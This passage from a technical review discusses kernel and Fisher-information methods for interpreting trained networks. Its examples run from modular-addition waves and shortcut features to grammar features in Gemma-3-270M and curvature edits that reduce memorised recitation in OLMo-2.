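The researchers compared standard training with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the top 20 eigenvalues held a significantly larger share of the spectrum than after standard training, and the kernel as a whole was orders of magnitude smaller. They concluded that the network had come to depend more on robust patterns. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they had shown that the top modes are robust for fixed kernels, not for kernels that change during training.

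Loo and colleagues inspected the eigenvectors of kernels from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For most measurements, they averaged the per-class kernels on 500 training images. The adversarially trained kernel had eigenvectors with visually interpretable features, but the initial kernel and the kernel from standard training did not. Their lack of such features seems to conflict with the recognisable top modes of infinite-width kernels. The difference may arise because an infinite-width kernel averages over all random weights, while the kernel of a single network retains the noise of one draw.

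Loo and colleagues also tested whether robustness is a property of the kernel. They froze a trained network's gradients and fitted a new linear model on them, with initial outputs of zero and only ordinary images as training data. With the kernel from adversarial training, this model was 55.5% accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51.8% for the adversarially trained network itself. With the kernel from standard training, it was 41.4% accurate, although this figure varied by about 10 points between runs. The standard network itself had almost no accuracy under attack. Loo and colleagues suggest that the fragile kernels from early in training contribute most of the network's function. A trained kernel's modes can therefore support robust predictions even when the network's own predictions are not robust.

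Adversarial training also made each class's kernel less specialised towards its own labels. They took this as a sign that classes share more features, but said it needs further study.

### The geometry of a materials kernel

In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) asked whether the modes can reveal groups that, unlike the classes in a classifier, are not given by the training labels. Their network predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting (conducts electricity without resistance). Its only input is the proportion of each chemical element. They computed the trained kernel on 16,414 compounds and, before looking at its structure, found that regression with it nearly matches the network's predictions.

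The spectrum was very uneven. Fewer than ten eigenvalues lay between 10⁶ and 10⁹, far above the others. To draw a map, they turned the kernel into distances,

d(x, x′)² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′),

and placed the compounds so as to preserve these distances as well as possible. The method, classical multidimensional scaling, amounts to using the top modes of the centred kernel as coordinates. Two modes accounted for 92% of the variance, and three for 95.3%.

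They used a standard algorithm to sort the compounds on the map into eight clusters, then named each cluster based on its most central members. Some clusters matched known families, including the copper-based and iron-based superconductors, and another contained materials that do not superconduct. The clusters' average silhouette scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, where a score near 1 means a cluster is well separated and a score near 0 means it blends into its neighbours. The recognisable families were at the higher end, so the map has some structure but no sharp borders.

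Distances between individual compounds were more surprising. Near the superconductor CeCoIn₅, most neighbours were variants of the same compound, but the next group included YbRh₂Si₂, which shares no element with it. In both materials the electrons behave as if they were far heavier than usual, and nobody had given the network this information. Distances around a copper-based compound were unrelated to transition temperature, which the network predicts. Even very close neighbours differed by about 20 degrees.

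The evidence that the network learned chemistry is only suggestive. Kaplan and colleagues showed that the initial kernel mostly preserves distances between compositions while the trained kernel rearranges them, but they did not draw a map from the initial kernel. Copper-based superconductors have similar compositions, so an untrained kernel might also group many of them. The link between CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ cannot come from shared elements, but it is only one pair, and a count of how often such links occur would be more convincing. The main map also uses unnormalised distances, so compounds with very large gradients may account for much of the 92%.

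They also examined the diagonal of the kernel, K(x, x). If every parameter shifts by independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the output on x is σ²K(x, x). Along one line through the map, K(x, x) rose at the borders between well-identified clusters, where one would expect the network's predictions to be least certain.

### Effects of the sample and the architecture

A kernel's spectrum, like a principal component analysis, depends on which inputs the analyst chose. If a feature adds a gradient vector of length g, perpendicular to all others, to each of n inputs, it produces an eigenvalue of ng². A feature present in 500 of 1,000 prompts therefore has the same eigenvalue as a feature with a gradient vector ten times as long that is present in only 5. A random sample can thus fail to reveal rare features, however strongly the network responds to them. Lin's language-model sample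 contained equal numbers of passages for eight parts of speech, which made it easier for each to appear among the top modes. The spectrum also depends on sample size. In Papyan's experiments, the cross-class cluster merged with the main bulk as the number of images grew.

The architecture can also produce interpretable modes without any training. In Lin's modular-addition network, the leading block of modes matched wave-like functions of the two input numbers at initialisation. The first layer's kernel has the inner product of the two inputs as a factor, so it is zero unless the inputs share a number in the same position. With random weights, the nonzero entries are all about equal, and the eigenvectors of such a regular matrix are waves.

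Comparing the top modes of the trained and initial kernels on the same inputs separates patterns due to training from those already prominent at initialization. A small subspace overlap score means that training produced the top trained patterns or moved them up the spectrum. In the three-parameter network, the initial top mode (0.8, −0.6) and the trained one (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0. If both modes of each kernel are included, the score is 2 out of 2, because two modes span every possible pattern on two inputs. The comparison is informative only if the number of modes is far smaller than the number of inputs.

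## Checking eigenmodes against features known in advance

It is hard to tell whether a suggestive eigenmode of a materials network or an image classifier is a real finding, because nobody has a list of the features these networks should have learned. Lin therefore started with two models whose solutions are known, a small network and a one-layer transformer, both trained on modular addition. Lin then applied the method to the language model Gemma-3-270M, using grammar as the reference.

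### Addition modulo 29

In addition modulo 29, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 29, so 20 + 15 gives 6. There are 29² = 841 possible pairs. The network receives each pair as a list of 58 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the position for a and another at the position for b (a one-hot encoding). It has a hidden layer of 512 units that square their inputs, and one output for each possible answer:

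f(x) = W₂(W₁x)².

The task is useful because its solution is known. In 2023 Andrey Gromov wrote down weights that solve it with waves. The input to a hidden unit with frequency k is

u = cos A + cos B, with A = 2πka/29 + φ and B = 2πkb/29 + ψ,

where φ and ψ are phases that differ from unit to unit. Squaring gives

u² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) depends on the inputs only through a + b, as the correct answer does. The unit's weight to output c is cos(2πkc/29 + φ + ψ). Over many units with random phases, the other terms average out, leaving one proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/29). The sum of this cosine over the 14 frequencies is 14 for the right answer and −½ for every other answer.

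Trained networks learn much the same solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes it as a majority vote among units, with one frequency coming to dominate each unit during training. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots a unit from a model trained on a more complex arithmetic task, and the unit's input across all pairs of numbers matches Gromov's wave of frequency 11 almost exactly.

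The formula for u² contains four families of features: waves in a, in b, in a + b and in a − b. Each family has a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies, giving 28 lists of 841 scores, and all the lists are perpendicular to one another. Two sharp drops in the trained kernel's eigenvalues mark off two blocks of 56 modes, each large enough for two families. Lin found that the first block contains the waves in a and b, and the second the waves in a + b and a − b. The subspace overlaps with the expected families were 27.54 and 26.53 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors. Networks trained with moduli 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

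The individual modes did not match individual waves, so Lin rotated the modes within each block. The rotation uses a measure of how much a list of scores v changes from one value of a to the next:

R(v) = Σ (v(a, b) − v(a + 1, b))².

This is zero for a wave in b, and 4 sin²(πk/29) for a wave in a of frequency k and unit length. Sorting the directions in the first block from smallest to largest R therefore puts the waves in b first, followed by the waves in a in order of frequency. Sorting again by changes in b puts the waves in b in order too. The resulting directions matched the waves one to one. For the second block, with steps along the diagonals, the match was only approximate, because a few waves in a + b mixed with waves in a − b. The procedure assumes that the numbers lie on a circle, though not that the network uses waves. For an unfamiliar network, an analyst may not know which inputs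 are neighbours.

Lin also tried to recognise a direction without comparing it to a list of features. Gradient ascent changed a random input to increase its score on one of the rotated directions. When the direction was a wave in b of frequency k, the resulting input had k peaks across the 29 positions that encode b. Someone who didn't know the solution could plausibly have inferred from these peaks that the direction was a wave.

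### What the input encoding produces by itself

The first block is there before training because the input encoding produces it, and the formula for the kernel gives the block's exact size. For the first weight matrix and output i, the layerwise kernel is

K₁(x, x′) = 4 (x·x′) Σₘ wₘᵢ² uₘ(x) uₘ(x′),

where uₘ is the input to hidden unit m and wₘᵢ is that unit's weight to output i. The factor x·x′ is 2 if the two pairs are identical, 1 if they share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. With many random units, the sum is itself proportional to x·x′, so the initial kernel is proportional to (x·x′)², which is 4, 1 or 0. Up to a common factor, its eigenvalues are:

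| Type of mode | Number of modes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Depends only on a, or only on b, with mean zero | 56 | 31 |
| Everything else | 784 | 2 |

The 56 modes of the first block all have the same eigenvalue, which is why the waves did not come out individually.

This block can also be described without waves. The 28 waves in a span every mean-zero function of a, and so do 29 indicator functions such as "a is 5", after subtracting each one's mean. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), another study of networks that learn modular addition, points out the same equivalence for functions of a + b. A high overlap between the second block and the waves in a + b therefore shows that the modes group inputs by their correct answer, which could also be true of a network that had learned the answers as 29 unrelated classes.

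The waves in a − b are better evidence. The correct answer does not depend on a − b, and these waves appear in Gromov's solution only because squaring the sum of two waves with the same frequency produces them. A network that solved the task in some other way would be unlikely to contain them. The second block is absent at initialisation and appears when the network starts to generalise, so it reflects training.

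*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar result for a ReLU network trained to add modulo 97. The paper computes the kernel from the gradient of each input's output for its correct answer, then averages over all inputs with the same answer, which leaves a 97 × 97 matrix. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix became standing waves as the network trained. This supports Lin's finding, but the test is weaker for two reasons. Averaging by answer removes every mode that does not depend on a + b. A matrix that treats all 97 answers alike also has waves among its eigenvectors whatever the network has learned, so training can only change which frequencies have large eigenvalues.

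### The activation part and the gradient part

The factor x·x′ is a special case of the product form that layerwise kernels share. To derive that form, suppose a weight matrix W receives activations r(x) and passes on h = Wr. Let sᵢ(x) be the gradient of output i with respect to h. Increasing the entry of W that connects the b-th activation to the a-th entry of h changes output i at the rate sᵢ,ₐ(x) r_b(x). Multiplying these derivatives for two inputs and summing over all entries of W gives

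K(x, x′) = [sᵢ(x)·sⱼ(x′)] × [r(x)·r(x′)]

for outputs i and j. The first bracket is the gradient part and the second is the activation part. A transformer applies the same matrix at every token position, so in general its kernel is a sum of such products over all pairs of positions. At the end of a transformer without layer normalisation, only the last position matters, and the two parts have simple forms:

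| Weight matrix | Activation part compares | Gradient part for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Final activations | 1 |
| Output matrix of the last MLP | Activations of the MLP's hidden units | A constant |
| Input matrix of the last MLP | Activations entering the MLP | With ReLU units, a weighted count of the hidden units active for both inputs |

In the first two rows, the gradient part is the same for every pair of inputs, so the modes are the principal components of the activations, whether or not the output depends on them.

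In the modular-addition network, the kernel of the last weight matrix is the similarity matrix of the squared hidden activations, Σₘ uₘ(x)²uₘ(x′)². In Gromov's solution, averaged over the random phases, this kernel's eigenvalues are four times as large for waves in a + b and a − b as for waves in a and b. The first matrix's kernel has the same modes as before training and does not distinguish the waves in a + b and a − b from other patterns. In this idealised solution, the second block therefore comes entirely from the last matrix, and a principal component analysis of the hidden activations would also find it, without using gradients.

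*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* measures the activations directly, using the "Fourier fraction", the share of the hidden activations' variance that depends only on a + b. It takes much less computation than a kernel, but it also needs a reference value. For the squared activations in Gromov's solution, the waves in a − b have as much variance as the waves in a + b, and the waves in a alone and b alone account for the rest, so a perfect network would score only 0.4. The fraction can also change while the activations span the same functions, because units with larger activations count for more.

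The activation part also affects training, because the network's current activations limit what gradient descent can easily change. Hazelden and colleagues call this self-referential bias. In a recurrent network, gradient descent was very slow to learn the parts of the target that were poorly represented in the current activity.

### A one-layer transformer

The transformer reads a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the position of the equals sign. Researchers had also already worked out how it solves the task. During training it learns to use a few key frequencies, which vary with the random seed. The model represents a and b as waves at these frequencies, and attention adds the two waves at the equals sign. The MLP then converts the result into waves in a + b, which the unembedding compares with each possible answer.

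The two families of features to look for are therefore added waves, such as cos(2πka/p) + cos(2πkb/p), and waves of the sum a + b, such as cos(2πk(a + b)/p), where p is the modulus and k is a key frequency. This test is harder than the one for the small network because the families contain only the key frequencies of that run. With two key frequencies, each family has four members, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

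In Lin's main run, the leading modes of every layerwise kernel overlapped with the expected family by 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4. The modes also changed from one kind of feature to the other where the known algorithm does. The leading modes matched the added waves for the attention matrices and the MLP's input matrix, and the waves of the sum for the unembedding. For the MLP's output matrix, the first modes matched the added waves and the next ones matched the waves of the sum.

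Four more runs, with other random seeds, gave weaker results. The table shows the overlaps as a percentage of the largest possible value.

| Key frequencies | Test accuracy | MLP input matrix, added waves | MLP output matrix, waves of the sum | Unembedding, waves of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 68% | 99% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 92% | 54% | 80% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 77% | 38% | 71% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 68% | 43% | 55% |

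For the MLP's input matrix and the unembedding, the overlap is lower in runs with lower test accuracy, as expected if the modes reflect how fully the network has learned the solution. Even the lowest overlaps are far above those for control vectors, which never reached 8%. But these runs generally did not develop sharp gaps in their spectra, and Lin suggests that they had not converged after 4,000 passes through the data. Without gaps, an analyst who did not already know the key frequencies would not have known how many modes to read.

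By the formulas above, the results for the unembedding and the MLP's output matrix reflect only activations. Only the attention matrices and the MLP's input matrix have a gradient part that varies between inputs. In this algorithm, the activations entering the MLP already contain the added waves, so the experiment does not show whether the gradient part helped for the MLP's input matrix either.

### Features that the experimenter puts into the data

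Another way to know the features in advance is to build them into the data. Earlier versions of Lin's paper did this with a toy model of superposition, but the version listed for ICML 2026 omits it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. The toy model compresses 50 input features into a smaller hidden layer and tries to reconstruct them with f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The spectrum of its flattened kernel had two drops. One tracked the number of features the model could reconstruct, and the other tracked the total number of features.

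The leading modes also matched individual features, but only after rescaling. Training had weighted the error on feature i by 0.8ⁱ, so Lin multiplied the gradients for output i by 0.8^(βi/2), tried several values of β and illustrated the match with β = 0.3. The training loss corresponds to β = 1, and being free to choose β makes a match easier to find. The input encoding also plays a role, because one term of the kernel contains x·x′, and the modes of x·x′ alone are always combinations of the 50 input features, whatever the network's weights are.

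Some planted features are ones a network should not rely on. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used image datasets with a known shortcut, meaning a property that usually predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. In one dataset the task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and 95% of the first group but only 5% of the second had a small patch in the corner. In another it was to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each group appeared against the matching background. They split a small convolutional network's kernel into modes and mapped which pixels each mode depends on. The modes with large eigenvalues depended mainly on the patch and the background.

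Lim and colleagues explain this with a linear network, whose infinite-width kernel is proportional to the inner product of the inputs. Suppose the data form clusters with perpendicular mean vectors of length 1 and variance 0.1 in every direction. A cluster with a share π of the data then has a mode with eigenvalue 0.1 + π. If two clusters with the shortcut each hold 47.5% of the data, and two without it each hold 2.5%, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the shortcut clusters 4.6 times as fast. The imbalance persists after training. The trained network's weight on a cluster's direction is π/(0.1 + π), which is 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. If the clusters had no variance, all four weights would be 1. Lim and colleagues also measured real image data and found that the shortcut labels predicted the true labels less well but aligned better with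 the top modes. A leading mode may therefore match a known feature because the feature is common in the sample, even if the task does not depend on it.

*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) studies networks that estimate parton distribution functions, which describe how a proton's momentum is shared among its constituents. Experiments measure only certain combinations of these functions, so physicists can calculate in advance which directions of change in the functions affect no measurement. The trained kernel's leading eigenvectors were perpendicular to those directions. This confirms that the kernel picked up the structure of the data, but the result was almost inevitable, because changes along those directions never affect the training loss.

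### Grammar in a language model

Gemma-3-270M has no known solution to compare with, so Lin used grammatical features instead. The data were 1,024 windows of text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Lin chose the windows by the part of speech of the next word, which the model has to predict, with 128 windows for each of eight parts of speech. Software tagged these words for part of speech and for properties such as tense and number. Lin dropped properties with fewer than 30 examples, leaving 14 features in all. Lin then compared the 25 leading kernel modes for each of the 18 MLP output matrices with the same number of principal components of the model's activations.

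The score for a match was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen window with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen window without it. Suppose three windows before verbs score 5, 4 and 1, and two other windows score 3 and 2. The verb window scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

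The best kernel mode had a higher AUROC than the best principal component for 13 of the 14 features. Lin repeated the comparison on three new samples of windows. The kernel did worse on none of the 14 features in the first sample, 3 of 14 in the second and 2 of 13 in the third, where one feature had too few examples. The table gives some of the results, with the kernel's AUROC before the principal components'.

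| Next word | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.969, 0.930 | 0.966, 0.905 | 0.959, 0.896 |
| Verb | 0.929, 0.919 | 0.976, 0.911 | 0.957, 0.908 |
| Past tense | 0.980, 0.960 | 0.987, 0.965 | 0.973, 0.947 |
| Pronoun | 0.862, 0.776 | 0.796, 0.741 | 0.821, 0.785 |
| Punctuation | 0.890, 0.890 | 0.852, 0.861 | 0.843, 0.859 |
| Singular | 0.769, 0.716 | 0.757, 0.730 | 0.817, 0.779 |

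This is the most important comparison in the paper, because the kernel's activation part alone could have produced good matches. Across all 41 comparisons in the three new samples, the kernel's average advantage was about 0.03, which is small but fairly consistent and suggests that the gradient part adds some information. The comparisons are not independent, though, because they all use the same model and some features largely coincide. For example, a finite verb in these stories is usually also in the past tense. Part of the advantage could also come from the mean, which this kernel keeps and principal component analysis normally subtracts.

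Each reported AUROC is the highest among 450 modes (25 in each of 18 layers), so selection inflates it somewhat. The best of 450 random modes, scored on half of the sample, would have an AUROC of about 0.62 for a part of speech and about 0.73 for a feature with only 30 examples in the full sample. Most of the reported scores are well above these values. The best modes were also always in the last seven layers, whereas modes that scored well by chance would have been spread over all 18. Selection therefore does not explain the scores. It affects the principal components in the same way, so it should not favour the kernel.

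It is less clear what the modes detect. Lin lists 20 example windows for a layer-15 mode that tracks nouns, and the next word is a noun or a proper noun in all 20. But 14 of the windows end in "the", three in "her" and two in a possessive such as "Benny's". The mode could represent the prediction that a noun comes next, or it could respond only to the last word of the window. The same is true of infinitives, since they often follow "to". Their scores were among the highest, between 0.98 and 0.999.

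### Controls for a sound study

These experiments suggest which controls a study needs before it attributes a match between modes and features to what the network has learned:

- Compute the same modes at the initial weights. If a pretrained model's initial weights are not available, one can substitute random weights of the same scale.
- Run a principal component analysis on the activations that enter the same weight matrix, with and without subtracting the mean. If the components match the features as well as the modes do, the gradients have added nothing.
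- Compare with random subspaces of the same size. When the result is the best of many modes, a better test is to shuffle the feature labels and repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best mode.
- Repeat the analysis on new samples and on networks trained with other random seeds. New samples from one pretrained model, as in the Gemma experiment, show only that the result is stable for that model.
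- Choose the layer, the mode and its sign on one part of the data and report the AUROC on another. Fixing only the sign in advance does not remove the luck in choosing the best mode.
- Score simple cues in the same way as the modes, such as whether the last word is "the".

None of this would show that the model uses the feature. Showing that would take an intervention, and Lin did not try one. The obvious intervention, moving the parameters along the direction Jᵀv for a mode v, tests very little because a small step in that direction changes the outputs in proportion to v by definition.

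An intervention on the activations would be more informative. For the output matrix of the last MLP, a mode v corresponds to the direction v₁r(x₁) + … + v_N r(x_N) in the activations entering the matrix, where r(xᵢ) are the activations for input i. For earlier matrices, reshaping Jᵀv to match the weight matrix and taking the strongest component of its singular value decomposition also gives a direction in the activations. The analyst then removes this direction while the model processes new text. If the mode represents an upcoming verb and the model uses it, the probability of verbs should fall where a verb comes next, while other predictions should change little. Removing a random direction and a principal component with the same variance would show how much of the effect is specific to the mode.

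## Using Fisher information to analyse language models

Fisher information helps researchers plan interventions on a language model by predicting their effects. A small change δ to the parameters shifts the next-token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Researchers have used this formula to choose which parts of the weights to remove, and have adapted it to changes in the activations. Others draw δ at random and look for inputs whose losses rise and fall together.

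### Removing flat directions from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a language model's weights let it recite its training text. They used K-FAC to approximate the Fisher matrix of each MLP weight matrix W in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They estimated the two K-FAC factors, A for the activations entering W and B for the gradients backpropagated to its output, on about 20 million tokens, with labels sampled from the model's own predictions.

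Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and uᵢ those of B, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each product uᵢvⱼᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W, and it is an eigenvector of the approximate Fisher matrix with eigenvalue λᵢμⱼ. Together these products form a basis, so

W = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The edit ranks the products by eigenvalue, keeps them from the top until they account for a chosen share of the sum of all eigenvalues, and sets the other cᵢⱼ to zero. For example, if B has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has 3 and 1, the products have eigenvalues 12, 4, 3 and 1. A share of 60% keeps only the top product, and a share of 80% keeps the top two. The ranking ignores the size of cᵢⱼ. By the quadratic formula, removing a product changes the predictions by about ½λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ², so the edit can discard a large part of W if, on average, the model's predictions barely depend on it.

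Memorised text can lie in directions where the average loss is flat, even though earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because each memorised passage is sharp in its own direction. Suppose one passage in a sample of a million has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction that no other passage uses. The average curvature in that direction is only 0.001, far below that of a direction in which every passage has a curvature of 1. Merullo and colleagues describe the sharp directions of single examples as largely cancelling in the average, but a large sample dilutes them rather than cancelling them, because no example contributes negatively to the Fisher matrix. Rare features disappear from the top of the eNTK's spectrum for the same reason.

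The activations fit this explanation. At the input to the layer-22 MLP, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. This is only a correlation. To test the explanation directly, Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to two of the three weight matrices in the MLPs of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They then prompted the model with 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also had it complete famous historical quotations.

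For comparison, they tried a simpler edit that removes a matrix's smallest singular values and needs no Fisher information. They also tried Balanced Subnet, which trains a mask over individual weights to make a model forget given passages. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
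|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Balanced Subnet worked much less well on quotations, which were unlike the passages it had trained on. The curvature and singular-value edits carried over better, but about equally well, so this comparison is weak evidence that curvature matters. Results from smaller models are better evidence. OLMo-2 1B still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, both edits cut the share of those wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit, but only to 67.8% with the singular-value edit.

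The curvature edit affected OLMo-2 7B's other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Trivia questions, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Advanced computer science questions | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| Advanced mathematics questions | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| School mathematics word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |

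In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

Because the edit is an intervention, it shows that recitation, recall of facts and arithmetic depend more on the removed components than logical reasoning does, but it does not show why. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model does arithmetic from memorised sums or calculates precisely using directions it rarely needs for other text.

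Merullo and colleagues' method finds its directions without any examples of memorised text, but they needed such examples to choose which layers to edit. K-FAC also ignores which activations and gradient signals occur together, so it may rank some directions wrongly. The edit doesn't permanently erase the memorised text. Changing the position of the prompt raised the average length of exactly reproduced text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back more of it.

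### Fisher spectra and switching components off

If curvature can guide what to remove from a model, it might also show which components the model depends on. Ji and colleagues tested this with their Fisher spectra of Pythia-1B, using a task that requires closing nested brackets correctly. They first identified 26 of the 144 attention heads and MLPs as a circuit for the task, using interventions alone. In one intervention, they removed the subspace in which the circuit tracks open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at about 60%.

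For each component at each checkpoint, they computed half the trace of its Fisher matrix, measuring each weight in units of the typical size of the weights around it. Multiplying this number by r² gives the average KL divergence caused by a small random perturbation of size r. They compared this number with the KL divergence caused by setting the component's output to zero (zero-ablation).

Changes in a component's trace between neighbouring checkpoints tended to accompany changes in its ablation effect, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the loss, the scale of the weights and the training step. But most of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model, since pairing each component's trace with the median ablation effect of all components gave 0.50. For 82% of components, the trace still matched the component's own ablation effect better than it matched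 substitutes of this kind. The median correlation between the values themselves, rather than their changes, was only 0.15. The trace is therefore a reasonable sign of when the model comes to depend more on its components in general, but a poor guide to which components matter.

The gain Fisher, a narrower quantity, correlated with the ablation effect much more strongly than the trace did. Ji and colleagues define it as the second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to g when a component's output is multiplied by 1 + g. Its correlation with the ablation effect was 0.98 for values and 0.97 for changes. This is not surprising, since setting g = −1 ablates the component and the gain Fisher describes the same intervention for small g. The trace adds up the sensitivity to every direction in the component's parameters, including many unrelated to switching it off. Once Ji and colleagues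 controlled for the gain Fisher, the trace had almost no remaining correlation with ablation.

They also counted each component's significant directions with a version of the effective-dimension formula. Changes in this count tracked changes in the ablation effect fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). They attribute this to circuit components gaining influence along directions that already matter, which raises existing eigenvalues without bringing new ones above the threshold. The spectra also had no gap, so there was no natural place to set the threshold.

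Measuring components one at a time also misses redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Changes in the sum of their traces tracked changes in the summed effects of the separate ablations (0.71), but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

Each ablation is a causal measurement, but the link between curvature and ablation is a correlation in one model on one synthetic task, so it may not extend far. At the final checkpoint, a related estimate of how tightly the data constrain each component ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16.

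### Directions in activation space

Editing weights changes the model for every input. Many interpretability experiments instead change the activations while the model processes a particular prompt, and the Fisher matrix has a version for this case. Let h be the activations at some layer and position, and let p be the model's next-token probabilities. In Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, the predicted effect of a small change δh is

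KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀHJ and H = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U.

Here J contains the derivatives of the final activations with respect to h, not with respect to parameters as elsewhere. U is the unembedding, and the matrix in the middle of H is the softmax weighting Q from the Fisher matrix of a classifier. From right to left in the formula, J turns a change at one layer into a change in the final activations, U turns that into a change in the logits, and Q measures how much the probabilities change.

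For example, take a vocabulary of two equally likely tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let h be the final activations, so that J is the identity. Then G = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The predicted KL divergence for the step (0.1, 0) is 0.005, and the exact value is 0.00499. The step (0, 0.1) has the same length but does not change the output distribution.

Distances between activations depend on the coordinates in which a network happens to store them, so two models with identical outputs could differ in which of two prompts is closer to a third in activation space. Suppose we rescale this model so that the first activation is ten times as large and the first column of the unembedding is one tenth as large. The outputs stay the same, but the step (0.1, 0) becomes (1, 0). The top-left entry of G becomes 0.01, so the prediction is still ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. In general, if the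 new activations are h′ = Mh for an invertible matrix M, then G becomes M⁻ᵀGM⁻¹, and the factors of M cancel in the formula.

Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergences in 99 cases, covering 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and three depths in each. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. A second-order approximation has to be accurate for small enough steps in any smooth model, so this result mainly shows that the calculation is correct and that the steps were small enough. The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger steps. In the two-token example, the step (1, 0) has a predicted divergence of 0.5 and an actual divergence of 0.43.

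The matrix is most useful for choosing interventions. Suppose an analyst wants to raise the log-odds of one answer over another, and let q be the gradient of these log-odds with respect to h. The plain step is along q. A step along (G + αI)⁻¹q can achieve the same first-order change with the least predicted disturbance, apart from the effect of a small damping term α. Picozzi predicted how much more the plain step would disturb the rest of the output, then measured this with both steps adjusted to have the same effect on the target. Over 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. When Picozzi edited 30 facts in GPT-2, the plain step disturbed the probabilities of other tokens about 10.6 times as much as the other step. The advantage fell further short of the prediction as the interventions grew, with average ratios of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 at three increasing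 sizes.

The damping brings back some dependence on coordinates, as it does in the Fisher kernel. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and applied a new αI, the recommended step changed by a median of 123% of its length. Converting the damping term along with G removed almost all of the discrepancy, but someone still has to choose the original coordinates.

The same formula can rank features by how much they matter to the output. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each of which ideally represents one feature. Picozzi switched off such features in Pythia-410M in 303 cases. The KL divergence predicted by the formula had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for how strongly the feature was active. An analyst could apply the same causal test to an eigenmode after converting it to a direction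 in the activations. The test measures how much removing a direction changes the output, but not what the direction represents.

Picozzi's most eye-catching result is about similarity between models. For 200 passages of text, each of ten models provides a distance between every pair of passages, based on its next-token probabilities:

d(x, x′) = 2 arccos Σₐ √(pₐ(x)pₐ(x′)),

where the sum runs over tokens. The average rank correlation between two models' distances was 0.88. For distances between activations in the middle layer, it was 0.62. The ten models include transformers and other architectures, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

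The 0.88 figure compares the models' output distributions, not their matrices G. It means that the models largely agree on which passages have similar continuations. Picozzi proves that models of the same language come to agree in this way as they become more accurate, so the figure is weak evidence that they share internal features. The lower figure for activations does not show that their internal features differ either, since a change of coordinates can lower it without affecting any model's behaviour.

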